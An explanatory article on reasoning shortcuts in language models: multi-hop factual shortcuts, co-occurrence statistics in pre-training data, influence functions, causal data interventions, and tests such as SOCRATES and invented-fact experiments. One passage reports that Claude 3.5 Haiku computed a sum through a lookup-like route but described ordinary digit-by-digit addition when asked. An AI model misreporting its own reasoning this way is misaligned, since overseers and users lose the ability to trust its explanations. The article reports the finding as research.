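# Reasoning Shortcuts in Neural Models and Their Prevention During Pre-Training

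## What a reasoning shortcut is

A reasoning shortcut is a method a model learns for reaching correct answers without the intended reasoning. It fails on questions where the shortcut and the intended reasoning give different answers. The term comes from research on neural networks, especially language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models often correctly answer questions that seem to need several steps of inference. Researchers want to know how often the models skip those steps, and whether training them differently would keep them from learning to do so.

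Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, use the question "Which continent will host the next Olympic Games?" Suppose a model learned from text written when Japan was the next host. It could reason that the next Games are in Japan and Japan is in Asia, so the answer is Asia. It could also link the Games directly to Asia, because the training text often mentioned the two together. Both routes give "Asia", so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. If the next host then becomes France, a model that goes through the country needs only that new fact to answer "Europe", while a model that relies on the direct link can learn the new host and still answer "Asia".

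Each link in the longer route is an atomic fact, a single relation between two entities. A question that takes two or more atomic facts to answer is a multi-hop question, and combining the facts is composition. In notation close to that of Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, a two-hop question has the form

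$$r_2(r_1(e_1)) = e_3$$

The question names the head entity $e_1$, the next Olympic Games. The relation $r_1$ ("host country of") leads from it to the bridge entity $e_2$, Japan, which the question does not name. The relation $r_2$ ("continent of") leads from Japan to the answer entity $e_3$, Asia. The shortcut replaces both relations with a single composite one, $r_{mul}(e_1) = e_3$, that omits $e_2$. If the host changes, applying $r_1$ and then $r_2$ gives the new host's continent, but the shortcut still gives Asia.

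### How a model learns, and how it answers

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The model processes a huge body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the true next token more probable. In the sentence "The next Olympic Games will be in Asia", the adjustment makes "Asia" more probable regardless of how the model arrives at it. The model might use a stored fact about Japan, or it might rely on co-occurrence, meaning that the Games and Asia have often appeared in the same passages.

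Fine-tuning is a later and much shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples. For example, in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the open OLMo-2 family on 21,606 examples, after the developers had pre-trained them on 3 trillion tokens. Shortcuts can enter at either stage. Much of the early evidence concerns fine-tuning, where researchers can inspect all the examples, whereas the Olympic shortcut would come from pre-training.

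A trained model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called a chain of thought, or it can answer immediately, in which case any intermediate step has to happen inside the network. Reasoning inside the network is called latent reasoning, or implicit reasoning in *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Recent models are still weak at it. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning switched off. The models combined two facts correctly at least 94% of the time when the prompt supplied the facts, but only 37–64% of the time from memory, even though they could recall every fact involved.

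A model's written chain of thought may not show how it reached its answer either. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly through something like a lookup table ("a number near 36 plus a number near 60"). When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described ordinary digit-by-digit addition with carrying.

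A shortcut usually comes to light when the test changes. An in-distribution test uses cases built like the training cases, while an out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ from them in some specified way. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. It had learned to classify the shapes by location, which had always predicted the right answer until then. Three rules (shape, location, number of white pixels) would have passed the in-distribution test equally well, so that test could not have distinguished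 them.

### Kinds of shortcut

Shortcuts differ mainly in which part of the question the model uses and which part it ignores.

In a subject-object association, the model predicts an entity that often appears beside the head entity, whatever the relation. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with "Barack Obama was born in". In the paper's example, Chicago is the place that appears most often with Obama, so a model that ignores the word "born" will choose it. The Olympic shortcut is the same kind of association over two hops.

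A model can also ignore the subject and give the commonest answer to the relation. Yang and colleagues have models complete a sentence about the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth, which breaks off at "hosted in the country of". The right answer is the United States, by way of 1984. But "United States" is also a very common ending to "the country of", so a model can be right without retrieving 1984 at all. The same guess would be wrong for anyone born in 1988, when Seoul was the host. (The prompt is doubly unsafe as a test of reasoning, since Johansson and the United States appear together in plenty of text.)

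A third cue is the answer's position in a passage. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on questions whose answer is a phrase in an accompanying passage. They used only questions with the answer in the passage's first sentence. They measured performance with F1, which scores word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. BERT scored 85.8 on new questions with the answer in the first sentence, but 12.1 on questions with the answer further down.

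The last main kind of shortcut is matching a surface pattern, where the model relies mostly on the form of the input rather than its meaning. Shaib and colleagues found that a model which answers "Where is Paris located?" with "France" also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense string with the same sequence of parts of speech. This example is extreme, since in their controlled experiment random words of the right grammatical type produced the correct answer at most 28% of the time, but replacing key words with their opposites left accuracy at 90% or more. When the researchers put the same kind of entity pairs into sentence patterns from a different topic, accuracy fell from above 90% to between 40% and 51%, which an association between entities such as Paris and France would not predict on its own.

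Models also rely on surface patterns outside factual questions. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on chains of additions and subtractions with shuffled steps. The model learned to combine the numbers while ignoring their roles. This works for $a + 5$, where order makes no difference, but fails for $5 - a$.

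The terminology is not settled. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses "shortcut reasoning" for cases where a model exploits a hint in the prompt or a loophole in the grading while writing out a plausible argument. It tests for this by checking whether the answer still passes once the hint or loophole is removed. This is a related idea, but the shortcut depends on something planted in the task, while the one in the Olympic case comes from an association the model learned from ordinary text.

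### From Clever Hans to HotpotQA

In the early 1900s a horse in Germany, Clever Hans, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission of 13 people found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He was reading small changes in the questioner's posture as the taps approached the right number. Pfungst broke the link between the cue and the answer to see what ability was left, and most tests for shortcuts in neural networks still work this way.

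*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. A model will get this wrong if it assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Models could learn this rule from the standard training set, MNLI, in which 2,158 examples fitted it and 261 contradicted it. Four models, including a fine-tuned BERT, scored well on the ordinary test, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% on the HANS cases where word overlap misleads. Random guessing would give 50%. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe, so the data was at least part of the cause.

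Larger models have improved on this unevenly. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that most of the models it tested handled plain word overlap well, but the score of Google's Gemini-Pro fell from 76.2% to 47.2% when the second sentence was a complete clause taken from the first. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept" but does not imply it.

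The phrase "reasoning shortcut" appears in work on HotpotQA, a set of 113,000 questions, each written by crowd workers to require facts from two Wikipedia articles. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. A model is meant to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, and then find the award. But only one of the supplied documents mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can find the answer by matching those words alone. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found such a shortcut in 26 of 50 sampled questions of this type. When they added decoy documents in which the shortcut led to a false answer, a strong model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 42% to 27%.

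In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested the same dataset with a model that reads each paragraph separately and so cannot connect two of them. It scored 67 F1, close to the best systems at the time. Graduate students scored 87 F1 with all the paragraphs and 82 with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing. The researchers judged that only 27 of 100 sampled bridging questions needed more than one hop. The fault lay in treating the score as a measure of multi-hop reasoning, rather than in the models alone, because skipping an unnecessary step is not an error.

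Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) found more direct evidence of a problem in multi-hop question answering systems. Several leading systems answered full HotpotQA questions correctly but failed many of the simpler questions that make them up. Dataset builders responded with stricter designs. *MuSiQue* (2021), for instance, builds its questions by combining single-hop ones, choosing pairs in which the answer to the first appears in the wording of the second.

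In all of these reading tests, the shortcut is in documents that the researchers give the model and can rewrite. The Olympic shortcut is instead in the model's memory, which is much harder to inspect or repair.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped the scattered findings under the name "shortcut learning". They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising the hospital from a metal token that technicians place in the picture. They advise against crediting a network with a higher ability when a shortcut would explain the result, a principle they adapted from animal psychology.

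### When a shortcut is a fault

The definition depends on an "intended" solution, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. Very few papers used the statistical definition, a correlation without causation. Researchers instead objected that a correlation was irrelevant to the task, that it did not generalise to new data, that a human would not use it, or that it was harmful. These grounds can conflict. The direct link from the Games to Asia fails to generalise once the host changes, but it is relevant to the task, and many people would answer from the same kind of memory.

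Ju and colleagues hold that any route that skips the bridge entity violates the causal order of the facts. This seems too strict as a general rule. "The next Olympic Games will be in Asia" was a true statement that a newspaper could print, and a model that stored it had learned something. Some composite facts also never go out of date. Johansson's birth year and the host of the 1984 Games are both fixed, so a memorised link between them will stay correct.

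Elazar and colleagues point out that if a model has never seen Enrico Fermi's birthplace, Rome is a sensible guess because his name is Italian. They object to models that rely on such associations for facts that their training text did state. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that removing too many correlations from a dataset discards meaningful signal. A pre-training method that suppressed every direct association would presumably suppress a good deal of knowledge too.

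Memorising can also support reasoning, because a model needs atomic facts before it can compose them. In an experiment in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a model that first memorised one relation for 20 passes through the data later gave the correct composed answer 36% of the time, compared with 14% without this preparation. The experiment used only 100 facts per relation, and shorter preparation did not improve this score.

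A memorised composite fact becomes a problem in two situations. The first is when a premise changes, as can happen when researchers edit a single fact in a trained model. The shortcut then preserves an answer that the model's own atomic facts contradict, and this risk is why Ju and colleagues call for constraints on shortcuts during pre-training. The second is when someone takes the correct answer as proof of reasoning and expects the model to combine facts that no text has combined before. For example, Ju and colleagues ask who is head of state of the country of which Jerry Rivers is a citizen. The answer in their data is Donald Trump, and they found no Wikipedia passage that mentions both men. A direct association is therefore unlikely to help, though a model could still be right by naming the most frequently mentioned head of state.

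## Tracing shortcuts to the pre-training text

A model that links the Olympic Games directly to Asia must have learned that link from its training text. Researchers look for the source by counting how often two entities appear together in the text, or by estimating which documents made a given answer more likely. Both methods need access to the text, which most developers keep private.

### Counting co-occurrences

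To count co-occurrences, researchers list each entity's names ("United States", "US", "USA") and search an indexed corpus for passages that mention both the head entity and the answer entity. Yang and colleagues used WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data"), a search tool that covers several public corpora and ignores capitalisation. One of these is Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled to train its OLMo models. Version 1.5 holds about 4.4 billion documents.

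The result depends on what counts as a passage. Searching whole documents picks up pairs of entities that are unrelated and thousands of words apart, while searching single sentences misses a pair if the text says "she" instead of repeating the name. *LMEnt* (2025) addresses the second problem with a corpus in which entity mentions are labeled, which gives more accurate counts than string matching.

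For most widely used models, nobody outside the developer can run such a search, so researchers search a proxy corpus instead. Yang and colleagues pooled six public corpora with about 4.8 billion unique documents. They kept a question for SOCRATES, their test of latent reasoning, only if its head and answer entities never appeared together in any of those documents. A closed corpus might still contain the pair, so for questions with a country as the bridge entity, they also searched the roughly 400 billion documents that Google indexes. Removing questions whose pairs turned up in that search lowered the models' rate of correct composition by only 3% in relative terms, although just five models had enough questions left to compare. They didn't need a proxy for OLMo 7B because its developers had published every training sequence (a chunk of text that the model processes at once) in order.

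Yang and colleagues also used WIMBD to check an older test, Compositional Celebrities, which Ofir Press and colleagues published in 2023. Its two-hop questions ask for facts such as the calling code of the country where a celebrity was born. For 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85.3%), the head and answer entities appeared together in at least one Dolma document. This was true of every question in three of the 17 categories, which cover the country's capital, rounded latitude and rounded longitude. The share was lowest, at 20.5%, for questions that ask for the country's name in Urdu.

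The count is only a rough guide to where a shortcut was possible. One document among 4.4 billion probably teaches a model very little. Some matches are also likely to be accidental, because a rounded latitude is a number such as 38, which will appear somewhere in a long article about almost any celebrity. Yang and colleagues will have missed other pairs, because they searched a single corpus and did not try every alias. Still, a correct answer to most of these questions is weak evidence that a model combined two facts.

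### Text statistics and answers

The next step is to compare the counts with what models get right. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, did this for arithmetic. They counted numbers in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public corpus, and tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that had learned from it. They measured a performance gap:

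$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{most frequent } 10\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{least frequent } 10\%)$$

Here Acc is the average accuracy on questions whose first number belongs to that group. With two worked examples in the prompt, the gap for multiplication was 77.6 percentage points. The model's accuracy with 24 differed from its accuracy with 23 by more than 20 points. For addition, which GPT-J mostly got right, the gap was 16.8 points. For converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, the gap disappeared once the prompt contained eight examples.

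Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim. One rival explanation is that common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, though this wouldn't obviously explain the difference between 23 and 24.

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied single-hop facts, such as the capital of Canada. They counted how many documents in the Pile contained both the subject and each possible answer. GPT-J and three smaller models did worse on facts whose subject and answer rarely appeared in the same document. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the pattern remained. It also appeared in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though for these models the Pile was only a substitute for their actual pre-training data.

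Kang and Choi then tested a rule that uses no language model. Among the answers that fit the relation, it chooses the one that shares the most documents with the subject. This rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J, so the benchmark score doesn't show whether a model has learned the facts or follows the rule. GPT-J doesn't necessarily use the rule, because a document that mentions Canada and Ottawa will often state that Ottawa is the capital, and a model that learns facts properly also needs such documents.

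In 38% of its failures, GPT-J preferred a word that co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. For example, when asked who owns Bell Labs, it chose Google, which appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, over the right answer, Nokia, which appeared with it in 1,744. The share reached 95% for the facts whose right answers co-occurred least often with the subject. But that rise is partly built into the measure, because when the right answer hardly ever co-occurs with the subject, almost any wrong answer will co-occur more often.

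Elazar and colleagues went furthest towards a causal estimate without retraining models on altered text. They counted pairs within sentences of Wikipedia and a corpus of books, the text on which BERT was trained, and drew a graph of which variables they assumed to affect which. For a given subject and sentence pattern, they compared the subject's most frequent companion with the next most frequent one. For example, the browser Safari appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. Let $S$ be 1 if an object is the subject's most frequent companion and 0 otherwise, let $A$ be the event that the model predicts the object, and let $c$ be one of five bands for the number of shared sentences. The estimate is

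$$P(A \mid do(S)) = \sum_c P(A \mid S, c)\,P(c)$$

The notation $do(S)$ means setting $S$ by intervention instead of observing it. The effect is the value for $S=1$ minus the value for $S=0$, in percentage points.

They included sentences in which the frequent companion was unlikely to be right, such as "Safari was sold to". A model that always gave the true answer would have scored close to zero (0.23), so a high score can't come from knowledge alone. Across 25 versions of BERT with different random starting points, the average effect was 17.8 points, but it ranged from 1.9 for place of birth to 50.8 for continent and 57.6 for capital cities. By this estimate, place of birth, the relation behind the guess that Obama was born in Chicago, is among the least prone to this shortcut, and continent, the relation in the Olympic example, is among the most prone.

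RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, was an exception. When Elazar and colleagues trained their own version on the same text, its effect for subject and object was only 5.8 points. It relied more on the answers that usually follow a phrase, regardless of the subject (16.6 points, against 9.1 for the 25 BERTs). The researchers suggest the cause may be BERT's extra training task on pairs of sentences, which RoBERTa lacks. If two models can learn different shortcuts from the same text, counts alone can't predict which one a model will use.

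These studies are now mainly of historical interest as measures of ability, since BERT and GPT-J are years old and current models handle two-digit multiplication easily. Work on open models in 2025 and 2026 still finds a link between text statistics and answers, but a more complicated one. *LMEnt* found that a fact's frequency does not by itself determine whether a model learns or forgets it. Its 1-billion-parameter model was more accurate on facts whose entities appeared together under their explicit names, and when a fact first appears in training may also matter.

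*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) comes closer to identifying a cause. In controlled experiments on questions that compare two entities, the composition of the pre-training data determined which of three learning phases a model went through, and when. The researchers treat data statistics as one cause of the heuristics that models learn during training. They found the same phases in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text. This evidence is observational, but it makes it less likely that the phases occur only in small models.

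### Which documents influence an answer

Counting requires a guess about which words matter. Training-data attribution starts from the model's answer instead and estimates how each training document contributed to it. The ideal method would remove one document, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. Since nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, researchers approximate the result with influence functions:

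$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training document, $q$ is a question with its answer, and $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The gradients $\nabla L$ describe how small changes to the model's internal numbers would change the loss on each text. The matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves, and its inverse adjusts for the loss curving more sharply in some directions than in others. A large positive score means removing $z$ should make the answer less probable. For a large model, $H$ is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it as well.

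If the model answers the Olympic question through a direct link between the Games and Asia, documents that mention both should score high. If it composes two facts, the high scores should go to documents that place the Games in Japan and to others that place Japan in Asia.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pre-training documents against 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each model. The factual questions asked for things like the height of the tallest mountain. The mathematical ones covered two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points and simple linear equations. Then they searched the 500 most influential documents for each question's answer:

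| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain answers to individual steps, in documents ranked outside the top 500. The documents that ranked highly for the reasoning questions often contained a procedure. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics appeared in the 7-billion-parameter model's top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions, and in the larger model's for all 20. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas separate sets of documents influenced most factual questions.

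Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason with a general procedure learned from many examples rather than retrieve answers. They acknowledge that the models could instead depend on rare documents that the sample missed, since its 5 million documents are a small part of the training text. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and that seems right.

A bigger limitation for the Olympic case is that the models wrote out their steps, and the researchers measured influence on the whole written solution. They also chose tasks that the models solved at least 80% of the time. The result is good evidence that models can learn a procedure from pre-training text, but much weaker evidence about whether a model combines two facts when it answers immediately.

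Later work has made influence scores look less reliable. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested them on small models trained from scratch, one on the English Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that supported certain facts. The removed sentences should have been important for facts that only the first model learned. But among the ten most influential sentences for each of these facts, only 19% contained both of the fact's entities, while 66% contained just one.

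This may mean that the scores miss the true sources, or that sentences about Paris alone help a model learn that Paris is the capital of France. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the researchers had also removed many sentences that mentioned only one of the entities. Either way, a model may have needed the sentences that state an answer even if they rank low. This problem affects Ruis and colleagues' comparison less than their individual rankings, because they used the same method for both kinds of question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data.

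Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers could concentrate on text that demonstrates procedures instead of trying to cover every case. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) gives this some support, since training on sequences generated by explicit algorithms improved particular algorithmic skills. But *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

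### From correlation to cause

The main obstacle to treating the counts as evidence of causation is that well-known entities appear in more text of every kind. They appear beside more possible answers, but their atomic facts also appear more often and in more forms. So even a model that never used a shortcut would do better on two-hop questions whose head and answer entities often appear together, because it would have learned both atomic facts better. The same objection applies to the counts that Ju and colleagues made alongside their editing experiments.

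Elazar and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing two objects for the same subject, so the subject's fame can't cause the difference. Their estimate still assumes that they observed every relevant variable, and they say that the classic way to show causation is to retrain the model on altered text.

Sindlinger and colleagues started with 3,221 facts whose entities appeared together in at least ten Wikipedia sentences. For each fact the model had learned, they removed every sentence with both entities, and sentences with only one of them if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. After they retrained the model, accuracy over the 3,221 facts fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%, which seems to count against co-occurrence as the explanation.

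That figure understates the effect, however, because it includes facts that the first model had not learned. Their sentences stayed in the text, and the second model got some of these facts right. For example, removing "Warsaw" from much of the text made the model less likely to give it as a wrong answer about other capitals. The first model had learned about 660 facts, and the second failed on 261 of them, or roughly 40%. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the losses. The second model still got the other 60% right, perhaps because the search missed some sentences, or because the model inferred the facts from related ones or guessed well.

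*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) adds a control that helps with this problem. The researchers trained a model on Persian text after removing the sentences in which a fact's subject and object appeared together. The model still answered many of the facts correctly in Persian, so they then removed every sentence that mentioned the subject. Removing a similar amount of other text left accuracy almost unchanged, which rules out the loss of text itself as the cause of any drop in accuracy. Some of the facts the model still answered correctly may have come from English, which it already knew.

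*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) takes a more drastic approach, replacing most names in the pre-training text with placeholders. This limits what a model can learn about particular entities, but it can't show whether single mentions, co-occurrences or stated facts mattered, because it removes them all at once.

All of these removals concern single-hop facts. Testing a two-hop shortcut requires changing how often the head and answer co-occur while keeping everything else the same. Deleting the sentences that mention both the Games and Asia would also remove some that say Japan is the host. A better experiment would rewrite those passages so that the Games and Asia never appear together, but each entity and each of the two atomic facts appears as often as before. A control model would learn from a corpus with the same amount of rewriting in unrelated passages. Training each model several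 times would show how much the results vary by chance.

If the model had relied on a direct link, it should still correctly answer that Japan is the host and that Japan is in Asia, but answer the combined question correctly less often than the control model. If fame explained the correlation, both models should do equally well. Researchers could also run the experiment in reverse by adding passages that pair obscure head entities with their answers. A model that improved only on the combined questions, and kept giving the old answer after its bridge fact changed, would have learned a shortcut from the added text.

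## Testing trained models with shortcuts ruled out

Retraining a model on altered text takes a lot of compute, and outsiders can't retrain a closed model. It takes less compute to ask a finished model two-hop questions for which it is unlikely to have learned a direct link. If it answers correctly without writing any intermediate steps, it has probably combined the facts. Researchers have created such questions by searching for real facts that no text seems to connect, or by inventing new facts and teaching them to the model.

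### Building a test from real facts

Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES from real facts in Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They joined pairs of facts that share an entity. For example, the year 1954 links the birth of the Filipino composer Ryan Cayabyab to Linus Pauling's Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The model has to complete a sentence about who won the chemistry prize in the year Cayabyab was born.

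They chose relations so that each fact would be well known but the combination would rarely appear in print. This is most likely when there are many possible bridge entities and many head entities share each one, as with birth years. They also needed a fairly wide range of answers, which ruled out relations such as blood type. They left out chains that run from a novel to its main character and then to the character's creator, because people often mention novels alongside their authors. They also avoided facts that change often, such as who runs a company, so that models trained at different times would face the same test. This rule would exclude the question about the next Olympic host.

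Then they removed individual cases in which the answer could be guessed without the two facts. Their own question about Scarlett Johansson would not have passed, because the answer, the United States, is also her country of birth. The name of a university can also reveal its country, as with the University of Washington. They asked two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess the country from the name of the university or person alone, and dropped the case if either model guessed correctly. They kept the case of Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel.

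This left about 100,000 cases. The search for co-occurrences in 4.8 billion documents cut them to about 32,000. The researchers also required the two entities in each atomic fact to appear together at least once in Dolma, so that models had some chance of having learned both facts. Questions with a year as the bridge still outnumbered all the others, so they kept only a sample of those. The final set has 7,232 cases with 17 combinations of relations:

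| Bridge entity | Cases | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | Who won a Nobel Prize in the year a person was born? |
| Country | 166 | What is the national anthem of the country where a university is located? |
| University | 58 | Who founded the university where a person studied? |
| City | 33 | In what year did a person's birth city host the Eurovision Song Contest? |

The set is unbalanced because the search removed most cases where the head and answer entities appear together, and these cases are far more common for some combinations than for others.

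### Guessing and scoring

A model can still get a question right by guessing a common answer. Different models guess differently, so Yang and colleagues checked for this when they scored each model. They repeated each question with the head entity missing ("in the year the person was born") and again with the whole description missing ("in the year"). They discarded cases where the model answered both the full question and either shortened version correctly. They also discarded cases where the model listed several possible answers or named the bridge entity before the answer. Chat models tend to add explanations to their answers, so the researchers told them to fill in a blank and write nothing else.

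From the remaining cases they calculated latent composability:

$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{\text{cases with both atomic facts and the two-hop answer correct}}{\text{cases with both atomic facts correct}}$$

Dividing by the number of cases in which the model knew both facts distinguishes a failure to combine the facts from not knowing them. For example, a model that doesn't know when Cayabyab was born isn't marked down for missing the question about Pauling.

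The check for guessing discards only correct answers, including those where a model combined the facts but would also have guessed right. The measure therefore tends to underestimate how often models combine facts. This makes the successes more convincing, but a low score is weaker evidence that a model can't combine facts.

### What 41 models could do

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from nine families. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest overall, at 8.4% and 7.6%. Each still gave more than 430 correct answers. When the researchers let GPT-4o write out its steps, its score rose to 92.8%.

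Scores differed greatly by type of bridge entity. GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the bridge was a country and 5.7% when it was a year, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and 6.7%. Since 96% of the cases have a year as the bridge, the overall score is close to the score for years. Yang and colleagues note that the same models would have looked far more capable on a test made up mostly of country questions. The country scores may not hold for other facts about countries, because they rest on at most 166 cases, 123 of which ask for a national anthem.

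Yang and colleagues don't know what causes the difference. They suggest that pre-training data may combine facts about countries with other facts more often, giving models more practice at combining them, but they call this an untested hypothesis. The Olympic question also has a country as its bridge, so a model might be able to work out Japan first and then Asia.

Larger models did only slightly better. On questions where both models knew the atomic facts, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Instructions didn't help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.1% when the researchers told it to think step by step internally and pointed it to the bridge entity.

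To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers built a second dataset with almost the same mix of relations but no filters, and scored it without discarding guesses. Average latent composability across models was about three times higher. This is good evidence that ordinary two-hop tests overstate latent reasoning, but it doesn't show how much of the excess comes from co-occurrence, because both the data and the scoring changed. The fame of the entities may also affect the difference, as it affects corpus counts, even though both scores include only cases in which the model could state the two atomic facts.

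Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo 7B through pre-training, using 557 saved checkpoints. They used the published training sequences to confirm that the head and answer entities never appeared in the same sequence. In 110 cases, the model knew both atomic facts at some stage and never seemed to be guessing. It answered the two-hop question correctly at some point in 13 of these, and in 12 of the 13 it first did so after learning both facts. A model that composes the facts would show this order, whereas one that had memorized a link between the entities wouldn't need the atomic facts. But testing 557 checkpoints gives the model many chances to be right once, and the researchers consider the number of successes too small for statistical analysis.

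### Teaching models invented facts

A search of public text can't guarantee that a closed model never saw a particular pair of entities together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing 693 chains of facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. No pre-training text could have linked Russ to Showing, so a model that names the city must have used the two facts.

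Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B, on these facts. The two facts in a chain were always in separate documents, and each appeared in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, with and without written steps, so that the models would learn to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, the training data included only the atomic facts. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about those 243 chains.

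The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and combined them well when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Accuracy can miss partial progress, so the researchers also measured the probability that the two open models, Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B, assigned to the right city. It was about as low as the probability they assigned to a city taken at random from another question.

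Balesni and colleagues tried two ways to help Llama answer two-hop questions. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, passes information through its layers in a fixed order. If it stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it has already passed the birthplace by the time it finds Hay. The researchers therefore trained the marriages into Llama's lower layers and the birthplaces into the layers above them, but Llama still couldn't answer the questions. They hadn't expected the order to be the whole explanation, since facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, giving an accuracy of around 50%. They also added a training signal that rewarded Llama for representing the spouse internally when it read the question. Llama learned to do this for the chains it had trained on, but not for new ones.

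The models did better when the two facts in each chain appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as latent reasoning, but they suggest that if Russ and Showing appear in the same document, a model can learn to predict one directly from the other, which is how a shortcut forms. The result therefore seems closer to evidence that the models learned a co-occurrence than that they combined two facts. Llama also had some success when the prompt contained the two facts, mixed with facts from ten unrelated chains, but that doesn't require it to retrieve anything from memory.

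The clearest positive result came from combining an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked about real properties of the language, such as who created it. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps. Since it also needed to know the real fact, its maximum score was probably about 65%, so it combined the facts in a little under a third of the cases where it could have.

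Some of the invented names may have contained hints. For example, one invented fact is that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a Finnish surname. Yang and colleagues' filter would have removed a case like this. But a surname gives no clue to someone's favorite programming language, so such hints are unlikely to explain the whole result.

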